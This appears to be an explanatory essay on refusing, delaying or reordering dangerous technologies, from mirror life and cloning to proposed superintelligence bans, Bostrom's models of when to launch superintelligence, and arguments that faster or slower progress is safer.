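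No one is known to have defected, but there has been little opportunity, since the scientists estimated in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's researchers expect that some people might still try to create it because they doubt the danger, trust their own containment or want a weapon. The mirror ribosome, a machine for assembling mirror proteins, may test scientists' restraint sooner, because it could be useful in making drugs and would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell. The post *Mirror Life: Through the Looking Glass of Biology* (2025) describes how scientists were already arguing in *Nature* in September 2025 about where to draw the line.

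### Refusals or long delays

A refusal looks the same as a long delay while it lasts, so years without a breach are weaker evidence of a lasting refusal than they seem. If the chance that somebody clones a person were 2 percent a year, the chance of seeing no clone in 29 years would still be 56 percent. But the average wait would be only 50 years, so the ban would amount to a delay. Even at 10 percent a year, the chance of 29 years without a clone would be about 5 percent. The absence of mirror life since 2024 is no evidence that a refusal is holding, because nobody could have made it by now anyway. For a ban to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the yearly chance of a breach has to stay near 0.1 percent.

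We can learn more from what people do once the original obstacle disappears. If cloning became as safe as ordinary fertility treatment and governments still banned it, that would be good evidence that they had decided against the technology itself. If they began to license it, the bans would turn out to have been a long safety delay. The reasons people give now hint at which would happen, since better techniques may resolve objections to the rate of miscarriage but will not resolve objections to deliberately copying a person.

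Another sign of refusal is that people don't keep the option open. The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, and the 1972 convention banning them has no expiry date. But the Soviet government signed the convention while expanding its programme, so a signature alone is weak evidence of a government's intentions.

The warning about mirror life is formally a call for delay, because it explicitly allows for the objection to be dropped if there is evidence of safety. It may amount to a refusal in practice, since the expected danger comes from the reversed molecules that define mirror life, and it is hard to see how research could remove that danger. Research might still show that the danger never existed, or produce reliable defences. RAND's strategy is closer to an outright refusal, because it aims for everyone capable of creating mirror life to choose not to, now and in the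 future.

### Was there much to refuse?

People find it easiest to give up things they don't want, so a list of technologies that societies have stopped will include many of little use. The list can look impressive even if attempts to stop valuable technologies nearly always fail. Suppose people try to stop 100 technologies, of which 80 are of little use and 20 are very valuable, and they succeed with 75 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The list will have 62 technologies, but only two of them will be very valuable.

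Several of the usual examples may be technologies that few people wanted. A 1977 convention prohibits military weather modification, but the cloud seeding that American forces tried in Vietnam was limited and unreliable. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle, and Sandberg notes that interest in them appears low. Demand is much stronger for his examples of failed control, which are strong encryption, file sharing and recreational drugs. People can also make or copy these cheaply and in secret.

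Maas argues that there is also a bias in the other direction. People forget the weapons that states gave up, just as they forget innovations that critics stopped early, and later observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. This is a fair point, but collecting more cases of restraint can't settle it, because a count would also have to include the valuable technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

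AI Impacts tries to avoid the problem by requiring a large incentive, but Korzekwa admits this is hard to establish. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from faster vaccines or geoengineering, but it is unclear how much of that any company or government could have kept. He considers this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation.

The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence, because the weapons are plainly useful to a state that fears its neighbours. Most governments that considered building them decided not to, often under pressure from allies. This shows that a single state can decide against a technology, but nine countries still have the weapons. None of the cases here is a clear example of the whole world refusing something that a major power badly wanted and knew how to make.

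### Two proposed bans on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity. They want a global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They suggest international monitoring for anyone who owns more than a set number of AI chips, a limit that could be as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Bostrom remarks that, on their view, building superintelligence would be far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death, because Americans on death row survive about 22 years on average after their first sentence and only 16 percent of death sentences end in execution.

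Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty has unlimited duration, so no date or test would end the ban automatically, though the parties could agree to lift it. Bostrom reports that the two suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the eventual transition. They seem to answer "yes, but much later", but that answer depends on human genetic enhancement, another technology that most countries now hold back. If countries continue to hold it back, a ban intended as a very long delay could become permanent.

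The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not say that meeting both conditions would be enough to lift the prohibition, so it leaves open whether superintelligence should ever be developed. Someone who never wants superintelligence can sign it alongside someone who wants it in twenty years. The statement doesn't define "broad" or "strong", or say who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

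The first condition mainly concerns timing, because safety research might eventually satisfy it. The second leaves open whether to develop the technology at all. A public that accepted the scientists' assurances could still say no, for example because people did not want to hand over important decisions to machines. The Asilomar statement on mirror life has no equivalent to the second condition, so evidence of safety would be enough.

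Maas writes that thinkers concerned with the long-term future have generally wanted safe, advanced AI to arrive eventually, but that permanently giving up the technology makes sense for those who consider safe AI astronomically unlikely. He is cautious about whether this could work. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it produced anything profitable, when one institution controlled the project, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

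AI also only partly meets Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban. Training the most capable systems takes large, expensive data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce as long as that remains true. But the incentives to develop AI are strong, and many companies and governments would have to comply. Korzekwa expects developers to capture more of AI's value than anyone could from geoengineering, and warns that inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous system from one updating a search engine.

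Countries would also have to comply with a ban on superintelligence more fully than they have with most earlier bans. A country that refuses nuclear power keeps most of the benefit even if its neighbour builds a plant, and the ban on biological weapons was still worth having even though the Soviet Union broke it. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, one breach as large as the Soviet one would defeat the treaty's purpose.

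## The case for earlier arrival

A treaty that delays a dangerous technology also delays any good it would have done. Some of the people who would have benefited die before it arrives. Others survive but go without it for years, and some of them suffer permanent harm in that time. For example, a child might go blind before a cure is available.

It is easy to underestimate the loss from a delay by counting only the first year's benefits. Suppose a new treatment will eventually save 10,000 lives a year, but doctors adopt it slowly, so it saves only 500 in its first year. If the treatment arrives a year late and doctors adopt it just as slowly, every later stage of adoption also comes a year late, and the total loss reaches 10,000 lives by the time use levels off. The loss is smaller if doctors adopt the delayed treatment faster, or if something better replaces it before many doctors use it.

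### Earlier COVID-19 vaccines

In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated what the world would gain from more vaccine factories. They modelled how much sooner a given capacity would let countries finish vaccinating, then valued the time saved based on the economic and health losses the pandemic was causing. Capacity for 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) was worth $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per course. Another billion courses a year would bring widespread immunisation forward by more than four months, and was worth $576 to $989 per course.

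The second pair of figures, $576 to $989, matters more for timing because it measures the value of adding to the supply and finishing sooner. The $5,800 is an average that includes the benefit of having a large supply at all. Extra courses are worth less because the people most at risk get the first ones, but they were still worth at least 14 times the $6 to $40 that governments were paying per course. A company that earns $40 from a course worth $576 has little reason to build more capacity, so the economists wanted governments to pay for capacity directly.

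These estimates are for capacity, but a vaccine helps only once someone receives it. If filters or trained staff limit production, a new factory may take some of them from an existing one. Demand can also run out. The South African company Aspen, which had a licence to make and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine across Africa, said in 2022 that it had received no orders.

Researchers also disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in its first year, while Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million up to 2024. If the lower figure is right, the health benefits of faster supply were much smaller than most estimates imply, but faster supply would still have been valuable because it would have reduced economic losses. The disagreement is not a reason to prefer later supply, since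 the vaccines had already passed their trials.

### Golden Rice

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A shortage of vitamin A can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections. The inventors of Golden Rice announced the first version in 2000, but no country had approved it for farming when Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) published *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*.

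Wesseler and Zilberman applied the reasoning of the canal example to India's delay in approving a crop. They calculated that, to justify waiting a decade, the government must have thought approval would cost at least $199 million a year. They also estimated that Indians lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay.

The $199 million therefore measures the harm, including political trouble, that officials would have had to believe in or fear. Nobody observed a harm of that size. The 1.4 million years depends on how many people would have eaten the rice and how much it would have helped them.

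In *Disembedding grain* (2017), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute that the rice was ready. They argue that the main obstacle was breeding a version farmers would want to grow, and that opponents had done little to delay it. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one came only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its version yielded less in field trials than the local varieties farmers preferred.

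If technical problems account for half of the decade's delay, opposition and regulation still caused the loss of about 0.7 million years of life in India, by the same method. Opponents have clearly caused some delay since then. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

### Superintelligence now or never

Bostrom extends the case for speed to superintelligence, which does not exist yet and might kill everyone. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, since people who refuse to play are safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and will die fairly soon without it.

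His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, which gives the life expectancy of 1,400 years mentioned earlier. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching gives people 1,400(1 − x) years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

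The quality of those years can matter too. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then beats never launching if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If life after launch is twice as good, the break-even risk rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The length of life matters far more. If a successful launch gives people only 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk is 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years are also twice as good.

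The model compares V(now) with V(never), so it addresses only whether to develop the technology, not when. It therefore does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. For example, a patient who has a 90 percent chance of dying in an operation today would first ask whether surgeons will be better at it next year.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk over time. The trade-off is easiest to see by asking whether it is worth waiting a little longer. Let p be the chance that a launch today would fail, and suppose that research reduces p at a proportional rate s. Postponing the launch has three effects, here per year of waiting and as a share of one long life:

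- The chance of a successful launch rises by s·p.
- A fraction m0 of people die while waiting, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p at a long life. This costs m0(1 − p).
- People live through the waiting time before taking the gamble. One year is a fraction m1 of a life that lasts 1/m1 years, so this adds m1.

Waiting therefore helps while

s·p > m0(1 − p) − m1.

This form of the condition and the following example are not in Bostrom's paper, but both follow from the formulas in his appendix. The example uses m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and s = 0.2 a year. If p is 20 percent, waiting gains 4 percentage points a year (the left-hand side) and loses about 1.9 (the right-hand side), so waiting is better. If p is 5 percent, waiting gains 1 point and loses 2.3, so launching at once is better.

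The two sides are equal when the risk p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s), which is about 11 percent here. Starting from 20 percent, the risk takes about three years to fall that far. Waiting until then gives an expected remaining life of about 1,159 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch. In the model, about 7 percent of people die during those three years, but the risk to everyone else falls by 9 percentage points. Repeating the calculation a year later gives the same launch date, because the risk has fallen but the threshold is still 11 percent.

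Bostrom finds that the longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8 months from an initial risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years from 50 percent. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is only 4.6 years even from an initial risk of 80 percent, because the risk soon becomes small. If research achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait, and launching at a risk of 95 percent is still better than never launching.

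The assumption of a constant death rate probably makes these waits too short. If 1 in 40 people died each year, there would be about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure, 170,000 a day, comes to only 62 million. Most people alive today have several decades before their risk of death becomes high, so fewer of them would die in the next few years of waiting than in the model. With the actual death rate of about 0.76 percent a year, the threshold in the example falls from 11 percent to about 3 percent, and the best wait from an initial risk of 20 percent rises from three years to about nine. The true figure is slightly lower than nine because today's population would age during the wait. At an initial risk of 5 percent, waiting about two years becomes better than launching at once.

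### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

So far every year of life has counted equally, however distant. Many people care less about years in the far future. A discount rate of 3 percent reduces 1,400 expected years to the equivalent of about 33 years now, and 40 years to about 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Discounting also lengthens the best wait in most cases, because gaining distant years justifies less risk to the near ones.

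A better quality of life after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent and the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, waiting would be better at any risk above about 34 percent, because it would raise the chance of reaching that life. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if the improvement in quality is large enough, since an impatient person does not want to wait for it.

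Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already expect many. He assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with those preferences would accept the gamble only if the chance of winning were above about 60 percent.

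The best waits in these versions of the model are:

| How people value future life | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once | 27.1 years |
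| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good after launch | Launch at once | 4.1 years | Launch at once | 2.6 months |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. That holds up fairly well when safety research progresses quickly, but when progress is slow, the best delay depends heavily on values. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, it ranges from none to 29 years, even among people who agree on every fact about the technology.

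The risk can still be very high on the best launch date. In the last row of the table, people who start with a 50 percent risk and wait 8.4 years face a risk of about 21 percent when they launch. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it is still 48 percent on the best launch date.

The estimates behind the risk-aversion figure come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and applying them to lifespans of 1,400 years is a big step. Without discounting, that degree of risk aversion lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to about 93 percent. Someone who places no value on years beyond the next hundred would refuse any risk above 60 percent.

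### People who cannot wait

The best date differs between people because some are much closer to death than others. If an 80-year-old has a 5 percent chance of dying each year and s = 0.2, the condition above gives a threshold of about 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for the average person in the model. A healthy 22-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Unless life after launch would also be better, the 22-year-old gains nothing from launching this year and should prefer to wait at any level of risk.

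Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose from a failure and more to gain from a success, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds. He argues that average remaining life expectancy is lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations. He doesn't calculate how much sooner the launch should come.

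The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. If people are better off for having lived a long time, the young deserve more weight, and they generally want a later launch. Bostrom rejects this view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less.

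Another view is that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. If so, a successful launch is worth less and a failure is especially bad for the young, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that long lives seem unattractive today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value being alive, but little evidence about whether a seven-hundredth year would be worth as much as a seventieth.

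### Would a successful launch extend life so much?

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing and that everyone would receive the treatment. Bostrom calls it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. A longer life would hardly change the best date. In the worked example, even endless life would raise the threshold only from 10.8 to 11.1 percent. But if success gave people only 60 years, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent, and the best wait when the initial risk is 20 percent would rise from three years to more than eight.

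Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, so fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom accepts this, and notes that even expecting such a breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer. If the death rate before launch fell by 90 percent, the wait in the example would rise to almost 16 years. He does not estimate how likely such a fall is, so anyone who expects rapid progress against ageing should favour a later launch than his main results suggest.

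In the models, every failure also kills everyone. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests), which would make the gamble less bad. But such a superintelligence could also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, and the models give that outcome no extra weight.

### What people want, and who decides

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the models replace people's actual preferences with a calculation about their welfare. If most people were asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd and refuse even 1 percent. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they misunderstand their own interests, and he is not willing to impose a gamble this large on people for their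 own good.

The basic models leave out people's concern for their children, which Bostrom discusses separately. A grandmother who would personally benefit from an early launch may want a later one for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, but they can do so only among relatives who are already alive. As Häggström points out, a person may also care about generations not yet born, and they cannot wish for an earlier launch for that person's sake.

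Readers of the online version raised similar objections, including that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help by explaining things better, and that most people already use devices without understanding how they work. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

Häggström also complains that the paper does not discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A reader objected that the surgery comparison leaves no room for the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the demand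 for consent, because a heart patient risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence would also risk the lives of people who had refused.

### Future generations

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for later work, an omission that has a large effect. In a footnote, he lets the risk of failure also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. The models therefore treat a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 97 percent of people certainly dying, if the survivors get the same long lives. Most people would think the two very different, since humanity could recover from the second.

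Häggström calls Bostrom's statement about his perspective a "deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will take the paper as a case for rushing, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom replied to readers that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth studying separately. He agreed that people may well quote the paper loosely. The paper recommends no policy, partly because attempts to change the date have other consequences. Based on a later model with several phases, Bostrom does tentatively suggest moving quickly towards the capability and then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment.

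The marginal condition gives a rough estimate of how the impersonal view would change the best time to launch. If humanity's survival is what matters, the harm from waiting is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes instead of the yearly risk that a person dies. GiveWell roughly estimated that extinction risk at 0.16 percentage points a year. If a successful launch would remove it, the initial risk from AI is 20 percent, and safety research still lowers the risk from AI at a rate of 0.2 a year, it is best to wait about 16 years, until the risk from AI is below 1 percent.

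Even on the impersonal view, some risk may be worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the calculation above, the threshold is about 3 percent if safety research is slow, at a rate of 0.05 a year instead of 0.2. Binder also warned that sharing safety techniques with selfish people who want to save their own lives would not always reduce the risk of extinction, because they should accept larger risks than humanity should and might launch sooner.

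## The case for later arrival and a safer order

On an impersonal view, extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also rules out everyone who could have lived afterwards. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how much would be lost and how long a delay would be worth accepting to avoid that loss.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

The argument begins with a reason to hurry. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year before people settle other star systems wastes some of it. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10^13 stars, that computers built around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at a time. Each century of delay loses about that many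 lives, or 10^29 a second. Even without simulated people, his assumption of 10^10 biological people around each star gives a loss of more than 10^13 lives a second.

Survival matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose settled space would produce the same value every year for a billion years. Starting a year late would lose a billionth of the total, while going extinct first would lose all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years, which is roughly Bostrom's figure. People could cause delays of only years or decades, and a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by as little as one in 100 million.

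Bostrom's conclusion is that utilitarians should maximise safety, and he does not say that later is safer. If hurrying made extinction less likely, the same argument would favour hurrying. (He adds that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should put more weight on speed, as in his later models.)

The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. Bostrom says it also works if knowledge, friendship or beauty matter in themselves, provided that value adds up across people and does not depend on when they live. But the figure of 10 million years is sensitive to two assumptions:

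- **No discounting.** At a discount rate of 1 percent, a delay of one year costs about 1 percent of the future's value, so a percentage point of risk is worth about one year. Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but the rate would have to be very low. At 0.01 percent, a percentage point is worth about a century.
- **A long future after the danger passes.** If people always face a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, they can expect to last about 1,000 years, and a percentage point is worth about ten of them. The future is astronomically long only if the yearly risk eventually falls close to zero.

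### Moving all of progress forward

The philosopher Toby Ord's Forethought essay on advancing all progress by a year considers two cases, which differ in whether humanity's end also comes a year sooner. Suppose humanity has 100 years left, and quality of life is 100 this year and rises by 1 each year. The total over the century is 14,950. Advancing progress by a year raises the total to 15,050 if the end date is fixed, but lowers it to 14,850 if the end also comes a year sooner.

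Ord gives an asteroid, a supervolcano and the death of the sun as examples of fixed ends. Ends that progress might bring forward include nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence.

Ord doesn't calculate what someone should do if they are unsure which kind of end to expect. If p is the chance that faster progress brings the end closer, the expected gain is (1 − p) times the final quality of life, minus today's quality. Advancing progress is worthwhile if p is below 50 percent in the example, or below 90 percent if life at the end would be ten times as good as now. So even someone who thinks humanity will probably cause its own end might want faster progress. However, this calculation assumes speed affects only when the end comes. If speed also changes the chance of an early catastrophe, Bostrom's argument suggests that this effect will usually matter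 far more than one year of life at any quality.

Ord thinks economists overlooked the problem because their models usually assume an endless future. In such a future there is always another, better year to bring forward, which he compares to a Ponzi scheme that never has to pay its last investors. Discounting the future also hides the problem, but it makes the case for faster progress depend on caring less about the people who live at the end. He would welcome an argument that progress lengthens human history by protecting people from natural disasters, but he notes that natural risks are small and that progress seems to have added larger ones.

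### Order, gradualness and distance

Most proposals for delay concern a single technology. Their supporters may want it to arrive after some other development, in smaller steps, or simply later. These aims are easy to confuse because delay can help with all of them, but they call for different measures.

The order in which developments arrive matters when one would make another safer. Companies that make DNA for customers can check each request for dangerous sequences. A benchtop DNA printer lets a laboratory make its own, so no company sees the request. It would be better if reliable screening, built into the machines, came before cheap printers. Suppose cheap printers are five years away and the screening is eight years away. A general slowdown in biology that delays both by ten years leaves the same three-year gap. Developing the screening three years sooner would close the gap, as would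 delaying only the printers by three years or licensing them only once the screening works.

Developing a technology in small steps, rather than in a sudden jump, can give people warnings and let researchers study something close to the finished technology before it becomes dangerous. A gene drive, for example, is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. Testing it on one island and then on several would make its introduction more gradual, but a ten-year moratorium followed by release across a continent would not. Delay can even make a jump larger, for instance if chips keep getting better while AI developers stop improving their software. Better measures than delay include monitoring that reveals a jump early and an agreement to slow down after one. Speeding up the early steps might also help, but only if the dangerous steps don't come sooner too, and they usually will.

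Later arrival gives people time for work that nobody can fully specify in advance, such as developing laws, professional norms and better relations between states. Scientists who want a broad public discussion before anyone edits human embryos want delay for this kind of reason. A safer editing technique would not replace that discussion. A later date would allow more time for it, as would starting now, but the extra time does little good if nobody uses it.

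A single proposal can seek both later arrival and a safer order. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence calls for proof of safety first, which concerns order, and for public support, which is mainly a reason for later arrival.

### Putting the defence first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a policy for influencing the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, including Sandberg, developed this into a principle for governments and funders. They suggest advancing three kinds of technology ahead of the risks they address. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a reactor. Defensive technologies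 protect people from it, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk, as wind power can in place of coal. Governments that subsidise low-emission energy are already applying the principle.

Well-meant support for research can also lead technologies to arrive in a more dangerous order. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) imagines a philanthropist who makes academic research more productive. People become healthier and richer, but the faster research also brings forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer deadly viruses. AI companies working mostly outside academia may be developing systems that could defend against such viruses. The philanthropist doesn't speed up that work, so the ability to engineer the viruses may now arrive before the defence.

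In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann objected that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is never possible to separate "the lions from the lambs". He thought military secrecy worked for perhaps five years, and that any division of subjects into useful and harmful would break down within ten. Clancy replies that several years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

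Developing the defence may also require the dangerous technology. Vaccine researchers use synthetic DNA, so slowing DNA printers might slow vaccine development as well. In such cases the best policy can reverse once the dangerous technology exists, because slowing the field then mostly delays the defence instead of postponing the danger.

These objections are much stronger for basic research than for specific products. It is hard to say whether a new result about how viruses enter cells will mainly help attackers or defenders, but easier to see that software for screening DNA orders, or better ventilation against airborne disease, will protect people more than it harms them. So the principle is more useful for choosing defences to fund than for deciding which sciences to slow.

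Ord points out that if speeding up all progress is bad but speeding up some parts of it is good, then speeding up the other parts must be even worse than speeding up everything. This is uncomfortable for supporters of progress who fall back on speeding up only some kinds, because that position may favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps favour delaying science and economic growth.

### The risk of waiting and the risk of arriving

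*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the distinction between state risk and step risk from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow with the time spent beforehand. Each year of delay adds a year of state risk, but it reduces step risk only if somebody uses the time to make the transition safer.

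McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research lowers this chance by about 1 percentage point a year. If so, delay reduces total risk as long as all other risks add less than 1 point a year. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so they are a negligible reason to hurry, but wars and engineered diseases matter much more.

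If risks other than AI total about 0.16 percentage points a year, as GiveWell estimates, McAleese's rate of safety progress would make waiting clearly better. GiveWell found the opposite mainly because it started with an AI risk of only 5 percent. People who are more worried about AI therefore tend to favour delay, because they think developing it is more dangerous and that safety research can remove more risk.

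Recent models of AI development include both kinds of risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the hazard rate has a state part, which depends on how capable AI already is, and a step part, which depends on how fast capability is rising. Safety knowledge reduces both. Pausing capability growth removes the step part for as long as the pause lasts, but the state part remains. Safety research can continue during the pause, and in the model a year of it reduces all later hazard by about 64%.

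For example, suppose that staying at the current capability has a hazard of 0.1 a year, and that the rest of development has a total hazard of 0.5. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. If safety research continues at the model's rate, a one-year pause adds about 0.06 to the hazard but reduces the 0.5 to 0.18, so the chance falls to 21 percent. If safety research also stops during the pause, the pause adds 0.1 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so the chance rises to 45 percent.

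Going more slowly has a similar drawback. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, in which half of the cumulative hazard is state risk. If development took twice as long and people knew no more about safety at each stage, the hazard from state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 percent. The extra time would have to cut the average hazard by a third to bring the chance back to 75 percent. Safety research in the model cuts the hazard by much more than that, but the rate at which it does so comes from fitting the model to a judgement about risk, so it is not evidence of how fast real safety research works.

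### The argument that faster is safer

If existing technology is dangerous, staying at the current level of technology is dangerous too. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that concern for long-term survival should therefore usually favour faster technological development.

Their simplest model assumes that the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. Faster progress then means less time at each level. Suppose people must pass through 50 years with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 50 years with 0.3 percent, after which they are safe. The total hazard is 0.2, so they have an 82 percent chance of getting through. At twice the speed, the total is 0.1 and the chance is 90 percent. But people reach the more dangerous period 25 years earlier, which triples their yearly risk for the next 25 years, so anyone watching only the yearly risk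 would think the acceleration was a mistake.

If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't make it more likely but can bring it sooner, as in Ord's case of a fatal invention. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when long-term survival is impossible, stopping at a primitive and fairly safe level of technology could give civilisation a much longer life expectancy. Their argument is about the chance of surviving indefinitely, so someone who mainly cares about the next few thousand years might reach a different conclusion.

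This simple model gives no reason ever to expect a safe period, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. Technology always raises the hazard directly, but a richer society can spend more on safety. It also has more reason to, because it has more to lose and extra consumption matters less to it. The planner spends nothing on safety at first, then more and more, so the hazard rises and later falls. This pattern is called a Kuznets curve, after the economist who proposed one for inequality.

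Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on two conditions:

- β must be greater than α, so that safety spending can outpace new dangers. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x halves, and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves.
- The value of extra consumption must decline quickly enough. In the model, a parameter γ measures this decline, and long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1, which means that each doubling of consumption adds less wellbeing than the one before. They use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

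In a simulation with growth of 2 percent a year and a current hazard of 0.1 percent, the hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. On Bostrom's figures, even this small gain would be worth millions of years of delay. The simulation is only an illustration, and some of its parameters were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

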